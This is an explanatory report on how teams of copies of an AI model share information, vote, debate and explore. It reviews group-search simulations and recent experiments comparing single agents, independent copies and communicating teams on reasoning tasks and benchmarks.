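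Partial successes can be much more valuable, because later attempts can start from them. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a copy has a 50% chance of getting each step right and has to start over if it fails. One attempt succeeds once in 1,024 times, and the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is only 9.3%. If ten copies instead all work on the same step and share the first correct version before moving to the next, the chance that at least one gets a given step right is 99.9%, so they have about a 99% chance of finishing the proof in ten rounds. They use a hundred tries at single steps, about half as many as the hundred independent attempts use.

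A single copy that saved its own finished steps would get part of this gain. It would need about twenty rounds on average, so ten copies only halve the time. The steps have to be done in order, so the other nine copies just make it unlikely that a round passes without progress.

The example also assumes that the copies can tell when a step is correct, and that every correct step leads towards the full proof. In many problems, a partial solution can look good but not lead to a better one, and if every copy builds on it, the whole group gets stuck.

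### When everyone copies the best solution so far

The political scientist David Lazer and the computer scientist Allan Friedman simulated this situation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). A hundred agents each hold a candidate solution, a string of 20 zeros and ones. Each digit's score depends on several other digits, so many solutions can't be improved by changing any single digit, and most of these are far from the best. In each round, an agent looks at the solutions of the agents it is connected to and copies one that scores higher than its own. If none does, it changes one digit of its own solution and keeps the change if the score goes up.

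Scores rose fastest when every agent could see every other, but the group soon converged on one solution and stopped improving. When agents were arranged in a line and could see only their immediate neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so different parts of the line kept working on different ideas and the group reached higher scores in the long run. Fast sharing was therefore better for a group that had little time, and it did no lasting harm on simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best solution.

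Human groups did not behave this way in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012). Groups of 16 people searched for high payoffs in a space designed with the features that were supposed to favour slow networks. Those who shared information did better on average than those who searched alone, and networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones. Mason and Watts attribute this to the participants' decisions about when to explore, which varied with the network and the payoffs. Lazer and Friedman's agents, by contrast, always copied a better solution when they saw one.

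A newer model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) suggests that the best network depends on what people do with their connections. Sparse networks produce better results if people mostly copy, while dense networks are better if they mostly combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none of them could reach alone. A densely connected group can get both benefits if it collaborates first and copies later. Copies of one AI could combine only what differs between their contexts.

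### Learning too fast from a shared record

A shared memory can reduce variety even if the copies never look at each other's work directly. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) simulated 50 people and a common "code" representing an organisation's accepted beliefs. There are 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. The people start with random beliefs about them, and the code starts with none. In each round, a person whose belief about a fact differs from the code's adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. The code moves towards the majority view of the people who are currently right about more facts than it is.

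The people and the code always come to agree, though not necessarily on the truth. They end up knowing the most when the code learns quickly from the people and the people learn slowly from the code. The code can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from it, and people who adopt its beliefs too quickly lose correct beliefs it has not yet learned. March also found that a mixture of fast and slow learners ends up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Until everyone agrees, most of the improvement comes from the slow learners, though the fast learners benefit most from it. He doubted that people would volunteer to learn slowly, but an operator can tell some copies to consult the shared memory less often.

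March's groups could also gain from replacing some of their members. When people learned quickly from the code, a moderate rate of replacement improved the code. The recruits knew less than the people who left, but they helped because their beliefs were different. When the world changed, with each fact having a 2% chance of flipping in every round, a group with fixed membership eventually did no better than chance, whereas one that replaced about a tenth of its members each round stayed moderately accurate.

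The obvious equivalent for an AI collective is to restart some copies with empty contexts, which removes whatever they have absorbed from the shared memory. This is likely to restore less variety than hiring did in March's simulation, because his recruits arrived with random beliefs, whereas the restarted copies all have the same weights.

The people in March's model also never observe the world, which AI copies can do. All their knowledge comes from sorting through the guesses they started with. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extends the simulation by letting people experiment for themselves, which greatly improves the group's learning if they do not experiment too much. Copies that can run tests are closer to this version, so a shared memory is less risky for them.

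### Dropping a good option too soon

Groups that share only raw results can go wrong too. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) adapted a model by two economists in which scientists choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better to her, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on a method sooner than less connected groups, but they were less likely to settle on the better one.

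A simplified version with ten copies shows why. Suppose the familiar method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Each copy tries the new method ten times and drops it if it works fewer than five times. If the copies don't share their results, each has about a 26% chance of wrongly dropping the new method, but the chance that all ten do so is less than one in 500,000. If they pool their hundred results and drop the method when fewer than fifty are successes, the chance of a mistake is only about 13%. But that mistake would make all ten copies drop the new method, leaving none to keep testing it and discover the error.

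Zollman's follow-up, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), uses research on stomach ulcers to illustrate the problem. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, though the idea later turned out to be right. In Zollman's simulations, a group can keep considering an unpopular idea either by limiting the information its members receive or by starting with members who hold strong opinions. If it does both, the members may never agree. The diversity of opinion has to last long enough for a fair test and then disappear. Wu and O'Connor's *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023) likewise warns that whatever keeps scientists exploring different theories can also delay agreement on a successful one.

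*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that limited communication helped only when the group was small, its members collected little data in each round, and the two methods were almost equally good. Similarly, in the example with ten copies, pooling is clearly better if each copy tries the new method a hundred times instead of ten, because the chance that the pooled results mislead them falls from 13% to less than 0.1%.

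This seriously limits how far Zollman's result applies to a large AI collective, since ten thousand copies can usually collect plenty of data. The danger remains where each test takes a lot of time or computing power, as with a week-long training run, or where the copies all make the same mistake in their tests, because collecting more results doesn't correct a shared bias.

Zollman's scientists also never try a method they currently think is worse. A group that used seed sampling would keep some agents on the new method while the evidence was weak, without hiding any results. Zollman keeps the agents' choices varied by limiting what they know, while Dimakopoulou and Van Roy share everything with the agents and make them respond to it differently. The second approach seems better suited to copies, because their operator can control how they choose and doesn't need to withhold information.

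### When to share, how often and in what form

If something else keeps the copies making different choices, they can share raw observations immediately. Sharing conclusions is riskier, because a copy that reads "method B is best" may drop its own line of work, whereas one that reads a table of results can still interpret it differently. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports a similar effect in an experiment with 16-person networks. People in densely clustered networks gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. A copy could therefore post its data as it works and withhold its conclusions until the others have formed their own.

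There is a good case for sharing some conclusions immediately. A correct solution that any copy can check ends the search, so the group loses nothing if every copy adopts it. In the ten-step proof, a copy wastes each round it works without the latest finished step. The group should be slow to spread approaches that are promising but unproven.

The copies also need enough time between exchanges to find out how well an approach works. If a test takes three days and they compare progress every hour, they will abandon approaches that start slowly before the results are in, which is the failure of commitment that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy describe. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, built a system of about ten thousand AI research agents that present their results at periodic internal conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone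 sees which is ahead. Asaria and colleagues regard the best interval between conferences as an open question, and have not yet compared their system with an unorganised group that has the same computing power.

The right amount of sharing also depends on the deadline and on what counts as success. Lazer and Friedman's fully connected group was ahead early, so copies with only an hour to work should probably share everything. March argues that when only the best result matters, several independent projects can beat one coordinated effort because their results vary more, even though their average result is worse. A drug company looking for one outstanding molecule could accept many poor candidates, while a company whose copies answer customers' questions would care more about the average.

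Seed sampling assumes that all agents face identical environments, as *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The copies in the scenario often face different ones. If a copy in one factory reports that a machine setting works, the report may mislead a copy in another factory with an older machine. That copy may have to repeat the test on its own machine before relying on the result.

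Language models also lack the explicit estimates and uncertainties that seed sampling uses. The nearest substitute is probably to give each copy a different written assignment, such as an approach it must pursue until it has a result. Even without assignments, random sampling varies the copies' plans somewhat, and writing a plan down helps a copy stick to it because the plan stays in its context. But if the weights make one plan much more likely than the others, most copies will write down that plan. Experiments in 2026 tested how far identical agents spread out when they explore an unfamiliar environment together.

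## Experiments in which copies vote or debate

Most experiments on teams of language models involve no exploration. Every copy gets the same question and cannot look anything up, so their reasoning differs only because of random sampling. The copies can vote on an answer, or they can debate, which here means that each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning and then answers again. Because no copy has observed anything the others haven't, a message can be useful by the conditional mutual information measure only if the sender has worked out something the receiver has not.

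### How many independent votes the copies are worth

When *N* copies answer independently, their chance errors partly cancel out, and the share of votes for the right answer varies less than a single vote does. Its variance is 1/*N* of a single vote's. If every pair of copies has a correlation of *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N* of a single vote's. By this measure, *N* correlated copies are worth

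*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, use this number to limit how often a majority vote can go wrong. With *r* = 0.25, sixteen copies count as 16/4.75, or about 3.4 votes, and a hundred count as about 3.9. However many copies vote, they never count as more than 1/*r*, which is 4.

Copies can make correlated errors without communicating. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, of which 80% are ordinary and 20% are misleading. Each copy has a 90% chance of being right on an ordinary question and a 40% chance on a misleading one. One copy is then right 80% of the time, and the correlation between two copies' correctness across all the questions is 0.25. A majority vote among five copies is right about 86% of the time. With more copies, accuracy falls back towards 80%, because a very large vote almost always returns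 the answer the model is most likely to give, which is right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models in general give quite similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, each with many good answers. They found that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models produce strikingly similar responses. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most responses compared time to a river or a weaver.

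*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, compared more than 350 models on questions with known answers. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Errors are presumably at least as correlated among copies of one model.

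Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, counted how many different answers five copies of a model gave to the same question. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave 1.45 different answers on average, and copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave 1.92. Some of this agreement is harmless, because copies that all know the answer should agree.

### Why debate may not help the average copy

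Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions a debate among copies is, on average, neither useful nor harmful to any one of them. In their model, a copy's belief consists of a positive number for each possible answer. It works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer:

1. To answer the question, a copy picks a colour at random, and colours with more balls are more likely.
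2. It reads the latest answers of all the copies, including its own.
3. For each answer it reads, it adds one ball of that colour to its urn.
4. It answers again from the fuller urn, and the next round begins.

Suppose a copy's urn holds *S* balls and a share *p* of them have the right colour. It reads *n* answers, of which *c* are right. Its new share is

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*).

The other copies have the same belief, so on average *np* of the answers are right. Replacing *c* with *np* gives (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. The belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value does not change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read one another.

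For example, suppose five copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If all five answer correctly, each copy's chance rises to 80%. If only one does, it falls to 40%. The average over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

The theorem is about a single copy's belief, but these teams usually vote at the end. In the example, a vote before any debate is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one round. By then the copies have all read the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and voting cancels out fewer of their errors.

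The model omits the most obvious reason to hold a debate, though, which is to weigh the arguments for each answer. Its copies just count answers, so a valid proof has no more effect than a guess. Only an experiment can show whether real copies do better.

Choi and colleagues tested debate among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The seven tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The copies debated for two, three or five rounds. In some versions each copy read all the others' answers, in others it read only a few, and in others a central copy combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

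| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads a few, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central copy, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without debate had the best average for both models. It also took the least computation of the methods that used five copies, because each copy answered only once. Debate did slightly better on a few individual tests. On the medical questions, for example, Qwen's best debates reached 81.6%, compared with 79.4% for the vote.

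In places, debate did worse than the theorem predicts. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time and a vote among five was right 99% of the time, but after three rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others, the team's accuracy was only 67%. The copies seem to have talked each other out of correct answers. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did better, though not in every kind of debate. On school mathematics, a vote raised its accuracy from 76% to 94%, and debating first made almost no difference if every copy read all the others. But with a central copy, the team reached only 80% to 83%, and when each copy read only a few others, it reached 84% after two rounds and about 94% after three.

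Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debates towards correct answers. In one version, a copy that had given a correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five rounds, but it requires knowing the answers in advance. They also tested two realistic versions. In one, copies kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both did better than ordinary debate, but their averages never rose above about 76%, slightly below a plain vote. The copies often had the right answer among them but lacked a reliable way to recognise it. Sharing answers should be much more useful where a test suite or proof checker can identify the right one, as in the example of the ten-step proof.

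### Ways to make debate useful

The neutral result depends on right and wrong answers having equal influence. Suppose that in the urn example each right answer added two balls and each wrong answer one. A copy's expected belief in the right answer would then rise from 60% to about 68% in one round. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that if copies state how confident they are, and more confident answers are right more often, then giving those answers more weight raises the expected belief in the right answer.

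Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to give confidence scores from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy, and to consider the scores they read. They also sampled ten responses to each question and started the debate with the five that included the most distinct answers. With Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%, although part of the increase comes from having ten attempts to choose from.

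On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions the models had not trained on, the two changes together raised accuracy from 33.5% for a plain vote to 36.1% with Qwen, and from 29.0% to 35.2% with Llama. To test whether some of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the confidence scores, Zhu and colleagues also trained copies only to choose the best answer, without using confidence, and gave them the same varied starting answers. The copies that used confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than three percentage points.

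This method works on errors that only some of the copies make. If the weights contain a misconception, all the copies may repeat it with high confidence, and the scores will not expose it.

Liu and colleagues trained models to judge the arguments themselves. Their version of the urn model adds a "private critique", in which each copy changes its belief after examining what it has read. If the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the copy's previous belief did, debate helps on average. However, the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because each new round is a smaller part of everything the copy has taken into account. The copies also read increasingly similar material, so *r* rises and combining their votes helps less. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

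To train this skill, they had a model solve a mathematics problem eight times, showed it two solutions with different answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct result. They compared it with a model trained only to solve problems alone. Five copies of each model then answered questions from four mathematics tests and debated for one round. With Qwen3-8B, the ordinary model averaged 54.2% when its copies voted and 53.6% when they debated, while the specially trained model improved from 56.7% with voting to 61.6% with debate. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the special training increased the gain from debate only from 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points.

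These results show that copies can learn to benefit from each other's reasoning, but they do not show that debating is the best use of the computing power. The five copies in the debate produced ten answers in total. The same trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% when it instead voted among independent answers, using 32 on three of the tests and four on the other. Liu and colleagues did not compare debating and voting with the same amount of computing power.

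Hu and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic theory of debate. They show that if at least one copy starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than any alternative, debate can amplify that answer. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that this does not contradict the neutral result, because the two theories describe different situations.

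The urn example shows how both can be true. If at least one of the five answers in a round is right, a copy's expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 60.3%. In the roughly 1% of cases where all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. Averaged over both cases, it stays at 60%. Having a correct answer in the round therefore helps, even when debate leaves the average belief unchanged. To show that debate beats voting, Hu and colleagues need further conditions that make correct answers especially persuasive.

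Yoa and colleagues built a system in which agents discuss a problem only when discussion is likely to help. A leader agent first answers alone. If the model gave any part of the answer a low probability, or spread its probability over many possible next words, the leader prompts another agent to criticise the answer. If the leader is still uncertain, it brings in other agents one at a time. On 500 mathematics problems, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the leader alone was right 80.0% of the time. Three agents that always debated reached 74.8%, a vote among seven reached 86.4%, and the selective system reached 87.2%. The selective system used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate.

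With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, scores on the same problems varied much less, from 73.0% for a single agent to 74.2% for the selective system. The proof that selective discussion helps also assumes much of what it is supposed to show, including that the leader is more likely to be right after it sees a correct answer. The practical result is more convincing. Most questions did not need a discussion, so skipping it saved most of the computation.

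### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

If shared mistakes are the problem, making the agents different should help more than adding copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, using seven sets of questions on school mathematics, science, formal logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in teams of two to sixteen agents. Some teams voted, and others debated for four rounds.

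The agents in a team could differ in their underlying model or in their persona, which is an instruction such as to act as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows how many agents each kind of team needed to match sixteen identical agents, and the best average accuracy each kind reached by voting at any team size.

| Team | Agents needed when voting | Agents needed when debating | Best accuracy when voting |
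|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 16 | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 2 | 76.9% |

The main finding is that two diverse agents beat sixteen identical ones, but the two differed in both model and persona. The first two rows cover copies of one AI. Giving the copies personas reduced the number of agents needed but raised their best accuracy by only half a percentage point.

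The comparison also somewhat favours the mixed teams. The figures for identical agents are averages over three teams, one for each model, so they do not show whether a mixed team would beat sixteen copies of the strongest model. And two voters can only agree or tie, so the accuracy of a two-agent vote depends partly on how ties are broken.

Yang and colleagues explain the results by counting "effective channels", or separate lines of reasoning, instead of agents. If each channel has a chance *α* of uncovering evidence that the team still lacks, *K* channels leave at most (1 − *α*)ᴷ of the original uncertainty. With *α* = 0.5, four channels leave at most about 6%. Sixteen copies that all reason the same way have only one channel, so up to half of the uncertainty can remain.

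The researchers estimated the number of channels without using the right answers. They converted each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how different the lists were. The estimate is 1 if all the agents reason identically and equals the number of agents if their reasoning is completely unrelated. On a set of science questions, the estimate for voting teams of identical agents was 1.20. Giving the agents different personas raised it to 1.35 and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Using different models instead improved accuracy by 2.5 points, although the estimate rose only to 1.25.

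So copies with different personas can sound more varied than different models do and still make much the same mistakes as each other. An operator who wants independent checks from copies should probably give them different evidence, tools or methods. But all of these experiments used small models, and a more capable one might change its approach more when told to adopt a different role.

### One agent with the whole budget

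A team usually uses more computing power than a single agent, which makes it hard to tell whether the teamwork helps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a team the same total number of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning before it answers, and the team had to divide them among its members. This is a small version of Sutton's question about whether an AI should use extra computing power on copies or on itself.

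Their theoretical argument rests on the data-processing inequality. A team produces its messages from the context a single agent would have, so the messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than that context does. A single agent could also write the same messages to itself and make the same decision as the team. A single agent that makes the best possible use of the whole context can therefore never do worse than an agent that sees only the messages.

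Tran and Kiela tested this on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They tried five kinds of team. One was sequential: a planner divides the question into steps, agents work through them in order, and another agent combines the results. Others included a debate between two agents and a group with different roles, such as solver and sceptic. The table shows average accuracy over both question sets and all four models.

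| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Different roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Teams clearly did better than a single agent when thinking was limited to 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. They may have benefited from the messages between agents, which didn't count towards the limit. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, although teams that debated and teams with different roles had almost caught up by 5,000. With unlimited thinking, the single agent did as well as or slightly better than the sequential team across several versions of Gemini.

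The exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 tokens, where debate reached 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Telling the single agent to consider different interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so much of debate's advantage may have come from making the model think longer. Token use was also not perfectly equal, because an agent could stop before reaching the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone wrote roughly half as much visible reasoning as it did in the sequential team but was more accurate.

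Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on mostly the same MuSiQue questions whether it worked alone or as a sequential team. Of 1,175 questions, it got 265 right both ways, 124 right only alone, 72 right only as a team, and 714 wrong both ways. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.61 between the two sets of results. If copies were this correlated, any number of them would be worth at most about 1.6 independent votes. But at least one of the two methods was right on 39% of the questions, compared with 33% for the single agent, so a reliable checker choosing between the two answers could do better than the single agent.

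The data-processing argument depends on one agent holding the whole context and using all of it well. Real models often overlook relevant facts in long or confusing texts. Tran and Kiela imitated this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead of the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly better at 70%, perhaps because working in separate steps helped it filter out the nonsense. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not eliminate it.

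The argument also concerns the best possible use of information and does not account for thinking time. Agents that divide a task can work in parallel and may finish sooner, even if they are no more accurate for the same total amount of thinking.

The argument's most important limit for the hive-mind scenario is its assumption that the single agent already has everything the team has. Ten thousand copies that have each read a different 100,000 tokens have read a billion tokens between them, far more than a language model can take in at once. Copies that gather new observations in different places also have information that no single agent had, so the argument gives no reason to expect one agent to match them.

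## Experiments in which copies explore and share findings

In 2026, several groups tested what a team of agents gains by sharing findings while exploring, mostly using copies of one model with the same instructions. A fair test compares such a team with the same number of copies working independently, because adding copies increases coverage even when they share nothing.

### Five copies that share against thirty-three that do not

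ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation that test how well a player handles something unfamiliar. Each game takes place on a grid and has no instructions, so the player has to work out what each control does, what the rules are and what counts as winning. A game has six to ten levels, and the later ones depend on what the player learned earlier.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, had teams of three and five copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 play all 25 public games. They chose this model because a copy working alone completes fewer than 1% of the games, whereas newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do so well that teamwork could improve little.

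The agents had no roles and no leader. Each had its own context and the benchmark's usual allowance of actions per level, and all of them could read and write in a shared folder of findings, evidence against particular approaches, and scores. Before starting, each agent claimed a numbered slot and named an approach that no other agent had claimed. Agents were instructed to switch to a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep one variation of their own even then. The experiment therefore tests sharing combined with rules against converging on one approach, which are similar to the diversity and commitment that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy recommend.

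A game counted as solved if any member cleared every level. Averaged over the 25 games, teams of three solved 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent copies. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Matching the team of three would take 13 independent copies, and matching the team of five would take 33.

These averages come from very few games. Teams of five played each of the 25 games 20 times and completed only four of the games. For the independent copies, Park and colleagues ran each game 64 times with a single agent and calculated how often a random selection of those runs would include a success. The last column applies the same method to 33 runs.

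| Game | Successes in 64 solo runs | Best of 5 alone | Team of 5 | Best of 33 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 20% | 52% |
| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 15% | 52% |

A team usually solved LP85, a game that no solo run finished. On AR25 and SB26, 33 independent copies would do much better than the team, although that estimate depends on one lucky solo run for each game. The figure of 33 is an average over these very different cases and could easily have been much higher or lower. The results for LP85 and FT09 are better evidence that sharing helped.

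Sharing also helped in games that nobody finished. Teams of five got further than the best of five independent copies in 18 of the 25 games. They got less far in the other seven, but their average shortfall in any one game was at most 0.85 of a level. On the benchmark's official score, which rewards clearing levels in few actions, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%. A copy working alone averaged 3.8%, and the best of five independent copies scored 8.8%.

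Independent copies were ahead of the teams up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, and Park and colleagues call the teams' early lag a coordination tax. By the end, the teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent copies. Even so, 33 independent copies would need 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five to match its solve rate.

Park and colleagues also tested Sutton's choice between copies and a single agent on a small scale. They gave a single copy five times the usual number of actions in LP85 and SB26, two games in which they already knew sharing helped. It never finished SB26, and its success rate on LP85 was at most 10% at any level. When they divided one copy's allowance among five, the team did worse than the single copy and got no further than the first level of LP85. Copying was the better choice only when each copy had enough actions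 to explore properly. The comparison equalises the number of actions in the game, but not the computing power used to think about them.

### Why one shared step can replace many attempts

Park and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of a task that has *m* stages. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time copy *i* would need to find the improvement at stage *j*. Independent copies succeed when the fastest of them has completed every stage by itself:

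*T*(alone) = minᵢ (*X*ᵢ₁ + *X*ᵢ₂ + … + *X*ᵢₘ).

Copies that pass on each improvement need only the fastest copy at each stage:

*T*(team) = minᵢ *X*ᵢ₁ + minᵢ *X*ᵢ₂ + … + minᵢ *X*ᵢₘ.

Suppose one copy needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while another needs four and two. Each would take six hours alone. If the first copy shares its result after one hour, the second can finish two hours later, so together they take three. The ten-step proof in the theory of group search works the same way. With only one stage, the two formulas are equal and sharing saves no time. The saving also shrinks if the copies all pursue the same idea after each exchange.

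In one packing problem, agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle, and they could check their score as often as they liked. A score of 1 would mean no wasted space. Over three hours, the best of 60 single copies of Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.883, while the best of 20 teams of three, which shared findings, reached 0.945 with the same total number of agent-hours. The best published score had been 0.894. These scores come from the best run of each method, so they show what teams can reach but give little evidence of how a typical run performs.

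In the winning team, the first agent noticed that placing pieces as low as possible leaves holes that later pieces cannot fill. It proposed placing each piece where it touches as many occupied squares as possible, but its own version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message without reading the code. It made the search fast enough to try every orientation of each piece within the time limit, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the box as occupied squares. The first agent's short message would have been of little use without the hours of programming that followed.

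Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also spent 96 hours as a team trying to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team trailed independent copies for about the first hour, passed the best known human result of 2,461 bytes after about 20 hours, and finished at 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent copies finished at 3,160 bytes. Late in the run, when the team's best program was 1,970 bytes, one agent had a 1,993-byte program that would have been discarded if the team had considered only the leading one. The agent combined its own way of saving space with a teammate's and produced a 1,959-byte program.

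Sharing did not beat independent work on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 realistic tasks in a computer's command line. A single copy of Sonnet 4.6 solved 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two solved 60.7%. When two copies worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4%. This gap between the pairs is only about one and a half tasks, and the comparison favours the independent copies because either of their two results can count as a success, while the team submits only one.

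Park and colleagues think the feedback was the main problem. In the games and the packing task, agents know at once whether they have made progress. In Terminal-Bench, the official grader runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks they can run themselves may be incomplete. For example, in a task about setting up a mailing list, the available check tests whether people can subscribe but not whether announcements reach them, so an agent can share a wrong solution that passes the check. Park and colleagues write that it is an open question whether sharing helps when feedback is sparse, noisy or a matter of opinion.

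### Teams that stop improving until they forget

A team of agents can stop improving even when it gets good feedback. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks, with an exact score after every attempt. In two of them, the agents wrote programs to solve puzzles, one about drawing rectangles on a grid of dots (AHC014) and the other about visiting squares on a grid in as few moves as possible (Frontier-CS Q171). In the other two, they sped up a program for a simulated processor and improved a script that trains a small language model for five minutes.

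All the agents used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents in the teams of four could open each other's programs and see their scores, but did not send messages. Three times during a run, the researchers ended every agent's session, deleted the record of earlier attempts, and started four new agents, with empty contexts, from the team's best program. Every method had the same dollar budget for a given task. The table shows averages over three runs.

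| Task | One agent | Four alone | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, score in thousands (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Grid moves, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Processor program, cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Language model, error in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The teams that forgot did best on every task, but the table does not show whether sharing or forgetting was the cause. Before the first reset, the teams differed from the independent agents only in sharing. At that point they were 13% ahead on the grid moves and slightly behind on the rectangles, and their progress had flattened on both tasks.

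To isolate the effect of forgetting, Tan and colleagues took stalled runs on the rectangle task and gave each agent 30 more attempts, either in its old session or after a reset.

| Stalled run | Gain if it continues | Cost | Gain if it forgets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four alone | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

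Forgetting beat continuing in all three settings, and it was cheaper because the agents no longer had to reread a long history. Tan and colleagues also conclude that forgetting works best in a team, but the evidence for this is weaker. The team's gains varied a lot across its three repeats (standard deviation 6.9 points). The team also started from a lower score, so the independent agents still finished slightly ahead after the reset, with about 1,053,000 points against 1,040,000.

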